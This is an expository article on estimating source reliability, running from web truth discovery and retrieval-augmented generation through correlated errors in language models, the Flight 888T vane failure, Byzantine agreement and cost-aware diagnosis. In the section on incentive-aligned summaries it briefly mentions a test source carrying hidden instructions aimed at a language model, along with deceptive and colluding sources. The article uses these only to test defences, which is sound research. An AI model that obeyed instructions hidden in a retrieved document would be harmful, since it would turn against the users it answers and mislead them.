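Database researchers call the same task truth discovery. Several sources give different values for one fact, such as a person's date of birth, and a program has to choose between them. Agreement between sources is stronger evidence when there are many possible answers. If two independent sources are each right 80% of the time and they agree on a yes-or-no question, their answer is right 94% of the time. If there are ten equally likely wrong answers, the sources will rarely pick the same wrong one, so an answer they agree on is right more than 99% of the time. This advantage shrinks when one wrong answer is much more common than the others.

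Google researchers applied the idea to much of the web in *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015). They defined a web source's trustworthiness as the probability that a fact it states is correct. Sixteen programs extracted 2.8 billion facts from more than two billion pages. The estimation loop resembled Dawid and Skene's, but started with every source's accuracy set to 80%.

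The extraction programs made far more mistakes than the pages did. Dong and colleagues illustrate the problem with eight pages and five extractors. Four of the pages give Barack Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan, and two don't mention it. The extractors make so many errors that each answer gets 12 votes. A simple loop would treat this as a tie and might rate correct pages as less trustworthy. The Google model therefore jointly estimates the true facts, the accuracy of each page, and the accuracy of each extractor. It gives more weight to extractors that usually agree with the others, which breaks the tie in favour of American.

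The extractors also found only one fact on each of more than a billion pages, which was too little to judge those pages by. The model could pool small pages from the same website. It scored the 119 million pages and 5.6 million sites from which, by its estimate, the extractors had correctly taken at least five facts.

To test the scores, Dong and colleagues picked 100 sites at random from those scoring above 0.9 and checked ten facts from each by hand. They judged 85 of the sites trustworthy. Among the other 15, the most common problem was that the facts were trivial. For example, a site about Hindi films can score highly by listing the language of each film as Hindi, which is poor evidence that its less obvious claims are correct.

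They also compared the scores with PageRank, Google's measure of the number and importance of the links to a page. Only 20 of the 85 trustworthy sites had a PageRank above 0.5. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for trustworthiness. Popularity and accuracy were nearly unrelated in a random sample of 2,000 sites.

The average squared error of the loop's probabilities fell from 0.105 to 0.054 when it started with source accuracies measured against known facts from Freebase, a public database, instead of assuming 80% accuracy for every source. Freebase also supplied much of the answer key for this test, so the true gain may be smaller.

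### What the estimates depend on

All of these calculations assume that the sources' errors are independent given the true answer. Sites that copy one another's mistakes break this assumption and will look accurate. Dong and colleagues noted that methods for detecting copying existed, but nobody had scaled them to billions of pages.

The sources must also be better than chance overall, or the loop may settle on the mirror-image solution, which rates the worst sources as the most reliable. Each source's reliability must be stable too. If a camera is right 90% of the time by day and 60% at night, and half its reports come from each, its estimated reliability will be 75%, which is too low for the day and too high for the night. Splitting its record into day and night solves this, but leaves less data for each estimate.

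A source's reliability can also change over time. If someone hacks a news account with an excellent record, the system will keep rating it highly until enough false reports accumulate to lower its rating.

### Rating documents for language models

Language models often answer questions using documents that a search program has just fetched, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The search normally ranks documents by how closely they match the question, so a well-written but false page can rank as high as a correct one. Researchers have adapted the older estimation methods to address this problem.

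RA-RAG, the system presented in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024), uses a loop close to Dawid and Skene's. A language model answers a set of test questions from each source separately. The system takes a weighted vote on each question, then scores each source by how often its answers matched the winners, leaving out questions it didn't answer. These scores set the weights for the next round. In one example, six simulated sources were asked when the eighth season of the television series *Shameless* would return. Two gave November 2018, one gave November 2017, and three had no answer. RA-RAG correctly chose 2017 because it had estimated that source's reliability at 89%, and that of the two that agreed at 26% and 32%.

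Using the ratings to consult only the four most reliable sources with relevant information, out of 1,000 simulated ones, cut the amount of text processed by 99% and lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 76.8%. In another test, some of nine sources were adversaries that were right only 10% of the time. With more than four adversaries, the accuracy of majority voting fell sharply, but RA-RAG's held up well. On yes-or-no questions, that many adversaries should have led RA-RAG to rate them as reliable and the honest sources as unreliable. But the test questions were open-ended, so the adversaries' wrong answers may often have differed, leaving the honest sources as the largest group in agreement.

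Hwang and colleagues then tried the method on real people, using Google News to find other coverage of those people's claims. The table compares RA-RAG's estimates with fact-checkers' verdicts and, for the account on X, the researchers' own checks.

| Source | Claims | Estimated share true | Actual share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 388 | 17.5% | 16.5% |
| Politician B | 104 | 53.9% | 60.6% |
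| A breaking-news account on X | 244 | 66.0% | 73.8% |

These shares describe only claims that someone thought worth checking, not everything the politicians said. RA-RAG judged 93% to 95% of the politicians' claims correctly but only 80% of the news account's posts, because less had been written about the recent events they covered. Hwang and colleagues expect the same difficulty with specialised subjects. Their source ratings also need periodic updating.

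*Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Li and Chen, 2026) also uses agreement, but across a network of documents. It links documents that support or contradict each other and gives each a trust score between 0 and 1. An optimiser looks for scores that are similar for supporting documents and add up to about 1 for contradicting ones. As with the three websites, there are two solutions, because replacing every score t with 1 − t satisfies these conditions equally well. The links alone therefore can't show which side of a contradiction is right. Li and Chen resolve this with human feedback that marks some documents as reliable or unreliable, and the optimiser spreads these judgements along the links.

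Li and Chen tested this on collections of about 800 to 1,000 documents, including false ones written for the test, with feedback on 30% of the documents. The share of factual documents among the top five rose from 38–57% to 77–96%, depending on the collection and the search method. Part of this gain comes from the design of the test. In two of the three collections, they invented the source groupings and never put true and false documents in the same group, so feedback on one document was a perfect guide to the rest of its group. On those two collections, with one search method, the factual share was 51% without trust scores, 62% when feedback affected only the marked documents, and 79% when it also spread through links of support and contradiction. Adding the invented groups raised it to 92%, but 79% is the fairest measure of what the method achieves.

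A simpler approach is to rate kinds of source in advance. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) multiplied each document's score for matching the question by a fixed rating for its kind of source: 0.95 for peer-reviewed research, 0.90 for government pages, 0.50 for blogs and 0.30 for AI-generated text. In a test with 120 health documents and ten questions, the share of the top five documents that were on topic, whether or not they were true (top-five precision), rose from 0.48 to 0.72. The share that were deliberately misleading fell only from 0.32 to 0.28, and it rose for two of the ten questions. The researchers set the ratings by hand, and a false page that a forger labels as peer-reviewed gets the highest rating.

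Other systems rate the document itself. In *DataRecycle*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) score web pages by their references, density of names and numbers, and neutrality of tone, all of which a careful forger could supply. They describe the score as a way to prioritise sources, not a calibrated probability that a claim is correct.

### Rewarding honest sources

Once a rating affects which sites readers see, site owners have a reason to manipulate it. A rule that rewards plain agreement is easy to exploit, because if most claims are true, a page that endorses everything will agree with its neighbours most of the time. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025) uses a score that removes this advantage. The score is the rate at which two sources agree about the same claim, minus the rate at which one source's answer on one claim matches the other's answer on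 a different claim.

For websites A and B, the score is 74% minus 50%, or 24 points. A site that always answers yes matches A on half the questions, but it also matches A's answers to unrelated questions half the time, so it scores zero. Jiang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a source maximises its expected score by checking the facts and reporting them truthfully. They judge each source only on claims taken from other documents, so that it can't choose the claims it is tested on. The summary leaves out sources that score below a threshold.

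In their experiments, a language model received seven sources per question: four reliable, one correct but very brief, one deceptive, and one containing hidden instructions to the model. On a set of ordinary search questions, the share of correct answers was 25.1% with a plain summary, 38.6% when only claims with majority support were kept, and 72.3% with source scoring. On a second set, the figures were 15.6%, 38.4% and 77.1%. Scoring cost about seven cents a question.

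Jiang and colleagues also added a group of four sources that contradicted every claim. Scoring by majority agreement rewarded this group and ranked the page with hidden instructions above the truthful ones, while the new score gave the group almost no credit. This result applies only to colluders whose answers don't depend on the question. A group that agreed in advance on a different answer to each question would match on the same claim more often than across claims, and would score well. The test also favored the four reliable sources, which all paraphrased one reference text and so agreed more closely than separately written pages would.

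### Judging a source by existing beliefs

A system with only one source can check that source only against its own prior beliefs. Suppose the system assigns a claim a prior probability of 10%. It also assigns an 80% probability to the source being good, meaning 95% accurate, and a 20% probability to the source answering at random. The source then reports that the claim is true.

If the claim is true, the chance of this report is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.86. If it is false, the chance is 0.14. The report raises the probability that the claim is true from 0.10 to 0.41. It also lowers the probability that the source is good from 0.80 to 0.53, because a good source would confirm a claim this unlikely only 14% of the time, while a random one would do so 50% of the time.

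The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann analysed sources of this kind, which may be reliable or answering at random. Erik Olsson's model also allows sources that are wrong more often than right, so an unlikely report has a stronger effect. Suppose the system starts by treating every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely. If the source then reports a claim the system considered 10% likely, its expected accuracy falls from 50% to 37%. The system will then treat the source's next report as evidence against whatever it states.

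The main argument for judging sources this way is that probability theory requires it. Anyone who accepts the example's starting figures must accept 0.41 and 0.53, because both follow from Bayes' rule. The practice is also familiar and useful. People doubt a stranger who tells them something absurd, and a control program that rejects a reading of 8,000 degrees from a water tank relies on assumptions about water to judge the probe. Often no other evidence is available.

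Ulrike Hahn, Christoph Merdes and Momme von Sydow object that the method can entrench early mistakes, because a system with wrong beliefs will distrust the sources that could correct them. Suppose the source in the example is good and correctly reports three separate claims, each of which the system had wrongly given a 10% chance. The system's trust in the source falls from 0.80 to 0.53, then 0.24, then 0.08. When the source correctly reports a fourth such claim, the system raises that claim's probability only from 0.10 to 0.11. The Kalman filter failed in the same way when it kept rejecting correct readings after someone opened a valve. In simulations, Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow found that agents who revise their trust like this can end up with less accurate beliefs than agents who never revise it.

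The fault lies in the starting beliefs. If claims that a system rates 10% likely come true 10% of the time, three unrelated ones will all be true only once in a thousand cases, so a source that confirms all three usually deserves suspicion. But this reasoning helps only if someone has checked the system's probabilities against outcomes, which may never have happened for a system without an answer key.

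Some of the damage comes from a shortcut in the calculation. After the first report, the claim and the source's quality are no longer independent, because if the claim is true, the source is more likely to be good. A program that stores only the two figures, 0.41 and 0.53, loses this connection. Suppose the source looks again and confirms the claim, and its errors in the two reports are independent. The full calculation raises trust in the source from 0.53 to 0.60, since a random source would be less likely to repeat itself. The program with two stored figures lowers it to 0.48, because the claim still looks slightly improbable. Keeping the full record of reports and recalculating from the start avoids this error but takes more memory and computation.

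A second source can also correct misplaced distrust, provided it did not copy the first. If another source of the same kind confirms the original claim, its probability rises from 0.41 to 0.81, and trust in the first source recovers from 0.53 to 0.77. A third confirmation raises these to 0.96 and 0.86, so the first source ends up more trusted than at the start.

The most effective remedy is to find out the truth occasionally. After the three surprising reports, trust in the source had fallen to 0.08. If the system later learns that all three were true, it can rate the source on its record instead of on how plausible the reports seemed, and trust rises to 0.96.

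## When does agreement between sources prove little?

A second report that a valve is open is good evidence only if the second sensor could have contradicted the first. In the earlier valve example, one report from a sensor that is right 90% of the time raised the probability from 10% to 50%. A report from a second such sensor with independent errors multiplies the odds by 9 again, which gives 90%, but a sensor that only relays the first one's signal leaves the probability at 50%. If a wiring fault makes the second sensor copy the first sensor's report half of the time, and its errors are otherwise independent, the two reports together multiply the original odds by about 15.5, compared with 81 for fully independent sensors, and the probability is 63%. Methods that estimate reliability from agreement have the same problem.

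### Ten sources that count as three

The effective number of sources is the number of independent sources whose average would be just as accurate. For n equally accurate sources whose errors have a correlation of r, it is:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

A correlation of 0 between sources' errors means that one source's error doesn't help predict another's, and a correlation of 1 means that the sources always err together. Ten sources with a correlation of 0.3 count as about 2.7 independent sources (10/3.7).

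The formula follows from splitting each error into two parts. Suppose each source's error has a variance of 10, of which 3 comes from a cause that all the sources share and 7 from the source itself. The correlation between any two sources' errors is then 3/10. Averaging ten sources divides the 7 by ten but leaves the 3 unchanged, so the average has a variance of 3.7. Adding more sources can bring this closer to 3 but never below it, so no number of them counts as more than 10/3, or about 3.3, independent sources.

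| Correlation of errors | 3 sources count as | 10 count as | 100 count as | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The formula is exact for averages but only a rough guide for votes. It also requires a value for r, which is hard to estimate without some known answers because sources that agree may all be right or all be wrong.

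### Flight 888T

An Airbus A320 has three angle-of-attack vanes, one more than the 737 MAX, so its computers can outvote a faulty one. On 27 November 2008, two vanes failed together on XL Airways Germany flight 888T, which was flown to check the aircraft's systems at the end of a lease. The aircraft crashed into the sea off the south of France, killing all seven people on board, according to BEA's *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*, an information sheet from the French accident investigator.

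Three days earlier, workers had rinsed dust off the fuselage without covering the vanes. David and Sartorius (2011), two BEA investigators, explain in *Hands across the sea* that water got into two of the three sensors and froze during the cruise. The frozen readings were 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, according to the official report as quoted on the pilots' website Code7700. They nearly matched and were normal for cruising flight, so the aircraft's monitoring gave the crew no warning.

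The crew then tested a function that prevents stalls by limiting the angle of attack. Airbus's manual for such flights calls for this test at about 14,000 feet, but the crew improvised it at about 4,000. They slowed the aircraft and waited for the protection to act. The true angle rose, but the two frozen vanes still showed about 4 degrees, and the protection never triggered. A stall warning sounded at 99 knots, close to the correct angle, and the investigators concluded from this that the third sensor was working. The pilots added full thrust, but the automatic trim had already moved the stabilizer fully nose-up, and they lost control. The recordings ended 62 seconds after the first warning.

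The *Interim Report* (2015) by BFU, the German accident investigator, explains the voting rule in its account of a similar incident on an A321. The flight-control computers compare each angle with the average of all three and reject any that is too far from it. As long as sensors 1 and 2 pass, the computers use only those two. Suppose the true angle is 14 degrees and the sensors read 4.2, 3.8 and 14. The average is 7.3, and the working sensor is furthest from it, so the computers discard that sensor. Taking the median would give 4.2, which is also far from the true angle.

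In that later incident, in November 2014, sensors 1 and 2 froze at 4.2 and 4.6 degrees as an A321 with 109 people on board climbed out of Bilbao. The protection acts at a lower angle as the aircraft speeds up, and this threshold soon dropped below the frozen readings. The computers pushed the nose down, and the aircraft descended at up to 4,000 feet a minute until the captain stopped it by pulling back hard on the sidestick. The computers rejected sensor 3, which was working correctly. The crew told technicians on the ground about a fault message for sensor 3, and the technicians first suggested checking the angles and, if necessary, switching off that sensor's data unit. The crew did so, but nothing changed. After reviewing the angles, the technicians realised that the two matching sensors might have frozen. Switching off the data unit for one of those two sensors disabled the protection,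 and the aircraft landed safely.

Other evidence on flight 888T pointed to the fault. One computer estimated the aircraft's weight from its angle of attack, and another from its take-off weight and the fuel it had burned. The two estimates differed enough to trigger a message to check the weight, but the crew didn't notice it. The frozen vanes had also not moved for nearly 40 minutes when the test began, and a check for overly steady readings could have caught that.

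The avionics engineer Peter Lemme argued on the blog Satcom Guru (2019) that testing each vane on its own is simpler and more effective than adding vanes. For example, a computer can check for a large offset during the take-off run. A US Department of Transportation rule requires A320-family aircraft to have flight-control software that better detects blocked vanes, including several blocked at once.

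### Shared mistakes as evidence of copying

Websites and databases often agree because one has copied another. *Data Fusion* (2015) gives an example with five sources, two of which copy from a third. A simple vote therefore gives the copied claims, including any mistakes, three of the five votes.

In 2009, the database researchers Xin Luna Dong, Laure Berti-Equille and Divesh Srivastava published a way to account for such dependence. It treats shared mistakes as much better evidence of copying than shared correct answers, because accurate sources will agree on most true values anyway. Suppose two sources are each 90% accurate, and every item has ten equally likely wrong values. If the sources are independent, both are wrong on 1% of items and pick the same wrong value in a tenth of those cases, so they should share a false value about once in 1,000 items. If they share eight in 100 items,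 copying is a far better explanation than chance. One source would produce about that rate by copying 80% of its items from the other and filling in the rest independently, as the table shows.

| Result on an item | Per 100 items, if independent | Per 100 items, if one copies 80% | Effect on the odds of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same true value | 81 | 88.2 | × 1.09 |
| Same false value | 0.1 | 8.0 | × 80 |
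| Different values | 18.9 | 3.8 | × 0.2 |

Shared mistakes are weaker evidence of copying when some wrong values are more popular than others. Yes-or-no questions have only one wrong answer, so the same two independent sources would share a mistake once in 100 items. If some questions are much harder than others, the expected number of shared mistakes rises further, because both sources will tend to fail on the hard ones.

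Shared mistakes don't show who copied whom. *Data Fusion* suggests comparing each source's accuracy on the shared data with its accuracy elsewhere. If two sites are 90% accurate on the items they share, but one is only 60% accurate on its other items, that one is probably the copier.

To count shared mistakes, a program must also identify which values are false, and that depends on knowing which sources copied. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) describes methods that estimate the two together, updating each in turn. The survey also notes that counting shared mistakes fails to reveal copying from a good source, because there are few mistakes to share. Such copying does less harm, but the copy still adds no independent support. Chains of copying and groups of sites that all copy from one original are also difficult to handle, since two sites can share mistakes without either having copied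 directly from the other.

### Language models with the same misconceptions

Two language models can make the same mistake without either having copied the other, for example because they learned from similar text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two public collections of multiple-choice results to measure how often pairs of models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. Across 71 models in the Helm collection, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models picked wrong options at random. Across 349 models in the HuggingFace collection, it was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

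Random picking is a low standard for comparison because some wrong options tempt both people and models. But some pairs of models agreed far more often than tempting options would explain. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated direct relationship between them. On the multiple-choice tests, models shared more mistakes when they came from the same company or had the same underlying design. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when their makers and designs differed, which suggests that the problem may grow as models improve.

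Later work supports this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Weaker members can make a vote less accurate than its best member even when errors are independent, as happened with the three websites. But if 15 models were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right on more than 99% of questions. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the legal questions, so some model had the correct answer to most of the questions the vote got wrong.

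*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared 568 forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found an average error correlation of 0.77. The correlation was 0.78 after removing questions whose answers the models might have seen in training. By the formula above, the three models count as about 1.2 independent forecasters. The study gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for people, so three human forecasters would count as 1.9 to 2.5. This comparison is rough because the human figures come from earlier research and because a surprising event makes all forecasters wrong in the same direction.

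One model is less effective at checking another when the two make the same mistakes. Suppose a model answers 100 four-option questions and gets 30 wrong. A second model answers the same questions and approves the answers that match its own. It is right on 95% of the questions that the first model got right, but wrong on half of the other 30. If both models chose the same wrong option on 60% of those 15 questions, the checker approves nine wrong answers along with 66.5 correct ones. The check is useful because the error rate among approved answers is about 12%, down from 30%. But the approval rate of 75.5% overstates the first model's accuracy, which is 70%.

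In the Helm data, Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. They recommend measuring each judge's errors against known answers, separately for every model it judges.

### Faulty parts that send conflicting messages

In the earlier example, five sensors could outvote two faulty ones only because every computer saw the same five readings. A damaged sensor might put out a borderline voltage that one computer reads as "open" and another as "closed". The computers can then act on different data even though each is working properly. They could compare what they received, but a faulty computer might send different values to different computers.

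In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease describe generals who surround a city and must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them may be traitors. They proved that, with spoken messages, the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if more than two-thirds of all the generals are loyal. A system therefore needs at least 3f + 1 participants to survive f faults, so it needs four for one fault and seven for two.

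Lecture notes from Imperial College London show why three are too few. A commander sends an order to two lieutenants, who then tell each other what they heard. Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander and "he said retreat" from Lieutenant 2. There are two possible explanations:

- Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and is lying about the order. Lieutenant 1 must attack, because the commander is loyal.
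- The commander is a traitor who sent different orders. Lieutenant 1 must do the same as Lieutenant 2.

Lieutenant 1 can't tell these cases apart, so to be safe in the first one he must always obey the commander. Lieutenant 2 must also obey him, for the same reason. A treacherous commander can therefore make one lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

Adding a third lieutenant solves the problem. Each lieutenant compares the order he received with the two that the others report, and follows the majority. If a treacherous commander sends "attack" to two of them and "retreat" to the third, all three end up with two attacks and one retreat, so they all attack. If one lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant gets the true order from both the commander and the other loyal lieutenant, so he follows it whatever the traitor reports.

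Engineers generally assumed that three processors could tolerate one faulty one until Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* that four are needed. The same paper shows that digital signatures reduce the requirement to 2f + 1 processors for f faults, or three for one fault. A signature lets each recipient check who issued a message, so a faulty processor can't alter another's message unnoticed.

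These methods guarantee that the working computers agree, but those computers can all agree on a wrong value, such as the angle from a frozen vane. The guarantee also covers only up to f faults, so it fails if a software bug affects all four computers at once.

### Tracing origins and mixing kinds of source

The simplest remedy for copying is to record where each item of data came from. If ten news articles cite one agency report, a program that traces them back can count them as one source. Repetition can sway language models, so tracing matters for them too. But the origin is often missing from the record, and tracing can't reveal a misconception that two sources acquired separately.

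Choosing sources that fail for different reasons helps in both cases. In the earlier example, the average of ten similar sources had a variance of 3.7, and adding ten more would lower it only to 3.35. Adding a single source that is no more accurate than any of the ten, but whose errors are independent of theirs, lowers the variance to 2.7 if the program weights that source correctly. Adding more similar sources could never achieve this, because their shared error keeps the variance above 3.

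The weight estimate on flight 888T was a source of this kind, since ice in a vane can't change the amount of fuel burned. A research project at EASA, the European aviation regulator, is looking for more safeguards like this because recent incidents have shown that a single cause can corrupt several air-data readings without triggering existing checks. A language model's answer could be checked against a different kind of source, such as the text of the law it cites or a test run of the program it contains.

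## When is another source worth its cost?

Even an accurate, independent source may not be worth using, because consulting it takes money or time and may not affect what the system does. Decision theory measures the benefit as the value of information, which is the expected result of deciding after seeing the new data minus the expected result of deciding now. Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis, set out the idea in *Information Value Theory* (1966). A source is worth consulting if this value exceeds its cost, whether the source is a laboratory test, a database or a user an AI agent could ask.

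### One decision, several sources

Suppose a control program can start a process or hold off. Starting gains 100 if conditions are good and loses 200 if they are bad, while holding off gains and loses nothing. The program estimates a 0.7 probability that conditions are good, so the expected value of starting now is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 10. The decision is close, because starting is better only when that probability is above two-thirds.

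With a perfect source, the program would start only when conditions were good. It would gain 100 in 70% of cases and nothing in the rest, an average of 70. Perfect information therefore adds 60, the most any source can add to this decision.

The next source is right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent of the data the program already has. There are four possible outcomes:

| Conditions | Report | Probability | Result of following the report |
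|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 0.63 | +100 |
| Good | Bad | 0.07 | 0 |
| Bad | Good | 0.03 | −200 |
| Bad | Bad | 0.27 | 0 |

The average result is 63 − 6 = 57, so the source adds 47. Following its reports makes sense, because good conditions are 95% likely after a report of "good" and only 21% likely after a report of "bad".

For a source with accuracy r, the same arithmetic gives a value of 130r − 70, as long as following the report is better than ignoring it. A source that is right 60% of the time adds 8. The value reaches zero at an accuracy of about 54%. A source that is right 52% of the time can lower the probability of good conditions only to 68%, so the program would start whatever the report was, and the source adds nothing. But a source that is right only 10% of the time adds 47, because the program can reverse its reports.

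A copy of data the program already has also adds nothing, since its report can't change the 0.7. And a good source loses its value when the decision is no longer close. If the program's initial probability had been 0.95, a contrary report from the 90% source would lower it to 0.68, and the program would still start.

### Buying reports one after another

Suppose the 90% source reports "good", and the program could consult a second source of the same kind with independent errors. If the second source disagrees, the two reports cancel out and the probability returns to 0.7, at which the program would still start. The second report therefore has no value by itself.

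But at a probability of 0.7, a third such source would be worth 47. The second source has a 13.6% chance of disagreeing with the first, so a plan to consult it, and then a third if the first two disagree, is worth about 6.4 before costs. If each report costs 2, the plan costs about 2.3 on average, for a net gain of 4.1. A program that evaluates only one purchase at a time would stop after the first report.

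The standard model for planning such sequences is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the true state of the world is hidden and actions can reveal parts of it. Aronsson, Rahbar and Chehreghani (2025), in *A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies*, apply it to programs that buy measurements before making a prediction. In simplified notation, the value of a situation is:

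V(b) = max { −L(b), max over a of [ −αc(a) + expected V(b′) ] }

The belief b contains the program's probabilities for the answer and for the measurements it has not yet taken. L(b) is the expected loss from answering now, c(a) is the price of measurement a, and α converts prices into units of loss. After each measurement, Bayes' rule turns b into a new belief, b′. The program stops if the first term is larger and otherwise buys the measurement with the highest value. Total spending may also have a hard limit.

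In principle, a computer can solve the equation by working backwards from the point where nothing is left to measure. But if there are 20 measurements, and each can be yes, no or still unknown, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible situations. Most programs therefore use an approximation.

### The greedy rule and where it fails

The commonest shortcut is to take whichever measurement offers the most information per unit of cost, then repeat the calculation with the result. Schütz, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *AFABench*, write the rule as:

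score(a) = I(y; a | results so far) / c(a)

Here y is the answer the program is meant to find, and I is the expected reduction in uncertainty about y, often measured in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. If a $100 scan is expected to remove 0.5 bits and a $10 blood test 0.1, the blood test removes twice as much uncertainty per dollar (0.01 bits versus 0.005), so it is done first.

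This rule is called greedy because it ignores what a result might make possible later. Suppose a machine fails exactly when its two switches are in different positions, and each switch is equally likely to be up or down. Checking one switch leaves the chance of failure at 50%, so the greedy rule gives each check a score of zero, even though checking both would show whether the machine will fail.

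A similar problem arises when one measurement shows which of the others matters. *Stochastic Encodings for Active Feature Acquisition* (Norcliffe, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with d yes-or-no measurements, one of which equals the answer, and an indicator that shows which one it is. The best plan is to read the indicator and then the measurement it points to, which takes two steps. The greedy rule starts with one of the d measurements, because the indicator alone gives no information about the answer. It reads the indicator next, and then needs a third step unless the first measurement was the right one. It takes 3 − 1/d steps on average, or 2.9 with ten measurements.

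The greedy rule takes less than one extra step there, but the gap can be much larger. Schütz and colleagues built an artificial data set in which a context reading shows which block of ten measurements is informative. With five blocks, the greedy rule takes an average of 8.9 measurements and the best plan takes 3.25, according to their theorem.

Maximising information can also be the wrong goal. Norcliffe and colleagues compare two sets of probabilities for three possible answers: 50%, 50% and 0%, and 70%, 15% and 15%. The first set has less uncertainty by the usual measure, but a program that must choose one answer would be right 50% of the time with the first set and 70% with the second. Similarly, the 52% source in the earlier example carries some information but could not change the decision.

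### Learning which measurements to take

Active feature acquisition is the branch of machine learning that trains a model to choose measurements case by case. Developers usually start with complete records, hide the measurements, and let the model reveal them at a price. Two patients may then get different tests, whereas ordinary feature selection picks one set of tests for everybody. Aronsson and colleagues sort the methods into four classes:

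- Cost-aware predictors, such as decision trees that take the price of each measurement into account when they choose the next branch.
- Model-based methods, which learn to predict the missing measurements and use those predictions to plan.
- Model-free methods, which learn a buying policy by trial and error in simulated cases, without predicting the missing values.
- Hybrids of the model-based and model-free approaches.

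AFABench compared ten methods on data sets that included handwritten digits, bank marketing and intensive-care records. Greedy methods were often among the best. Methods that look further ahead did clearly better on some data sets, including a clinical trial and images of clothing, but those trained by trial and error gave very uneven results. Schütz and colleagues plotted the choices of four methods, and only one had learned to consult the context reading consistently, though not always first. On the diabetes, bank and intensive-care data, taking the same measurements for everyone worked about as well as choosing them case by case. A developer should therefore try the simple methods before a complicated one.

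*Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher* (Meng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that avoids trial and error by learning from a teacher model with access to the hidden data. The method uses training records in which the correct answer and every measurement are known. For each partly hidden record, the teacher adds each missing measurement in turn, calculates how far the resulting prediction would be from the correct answer, and ranks the measurements by this error. A student model learns to reproduce the ranking from the visible measurements alone, and only the student is used on new cases.

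On a set of brain-tumour records, where experts had assigned the test costs, the student achieved 90% of the accuracy gain available from buying every test, at under a quarter of the total cost. Across six data sets, it matched or beat rival methods. When Meng and colleagues shuffled the brain-tumour costs among the tests, their method stayed first, while its strongest rival fell from second to last.

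The choice of tests explains only part of this performance. A student trained on a teacher that gave every test equal weight still averaged 76.7% accuracy on the tumour data, compared with 81.0% for the full method. Meng and colleagues also estimate that even an ideal student could reproduce only 30% to 53% of the teacher's choices, depending on the data set, because the visible measurements don't contain enough information. Their student can't stop early, so it decides which test to run next but not whether any test is worth running. Its teacher also looks only one step ahead, so it has the same limitation as the greedy rule.

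### Diagnosis at a price

Doctors face both questions with every patient. To test how well language models handle them, Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises called SDBench, described in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025). The player, a doctor or an AI system, reads a two- or three-sentence summary and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model with access to the full case file acts as gatekeeper and reveals only what the player asks for. If the file has no result for a test, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible one, because replying "not available" would hint that the player was on the wrong track.

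Each visit costs $300, and test prices come from a large US health system. Another model scores the diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counts as correct.

The researchers also built MAI-DxO, in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diseases, one chooses tests that would distinguish between them, and one looks for evidence against the most likely one. A fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and the fifth checks the panel's work for errors. The table shows the results with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3.

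| Player | Cases | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 56 | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 304 | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 304 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 in MAI-DxO, with a budget | 304 | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 in MAI-DxO, no budget | 304 | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| o3 in several MAI-DxO panels | 304 | 85.5% | $7,184 |

In one case, a hospital patient had drunk hand sanitizer. On its own, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests, the patient admitted drinking it, and a targeted test confirmed the diagnosis for a total of $795. Nori and colleagues concluded that o3 alone tended to order tests that were reasonable for the diseases it had in mind, instead of those that would reduce its uncertainty most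 per dollar. Weaker models often spent less because they never thought of the right disease and so didn't order the test for it.

The best configuration depends on how much a correct diagnosis is worth, which the table doesn't show. Using several panels instead of the budgeted panel costs $4,788 more per case and yields 5.6 more correct diagnoses per 100 patients, or roughly $85,000 for each extra one. That may be a low price for diagnosing a curable cancer but far too much for a mild rash.

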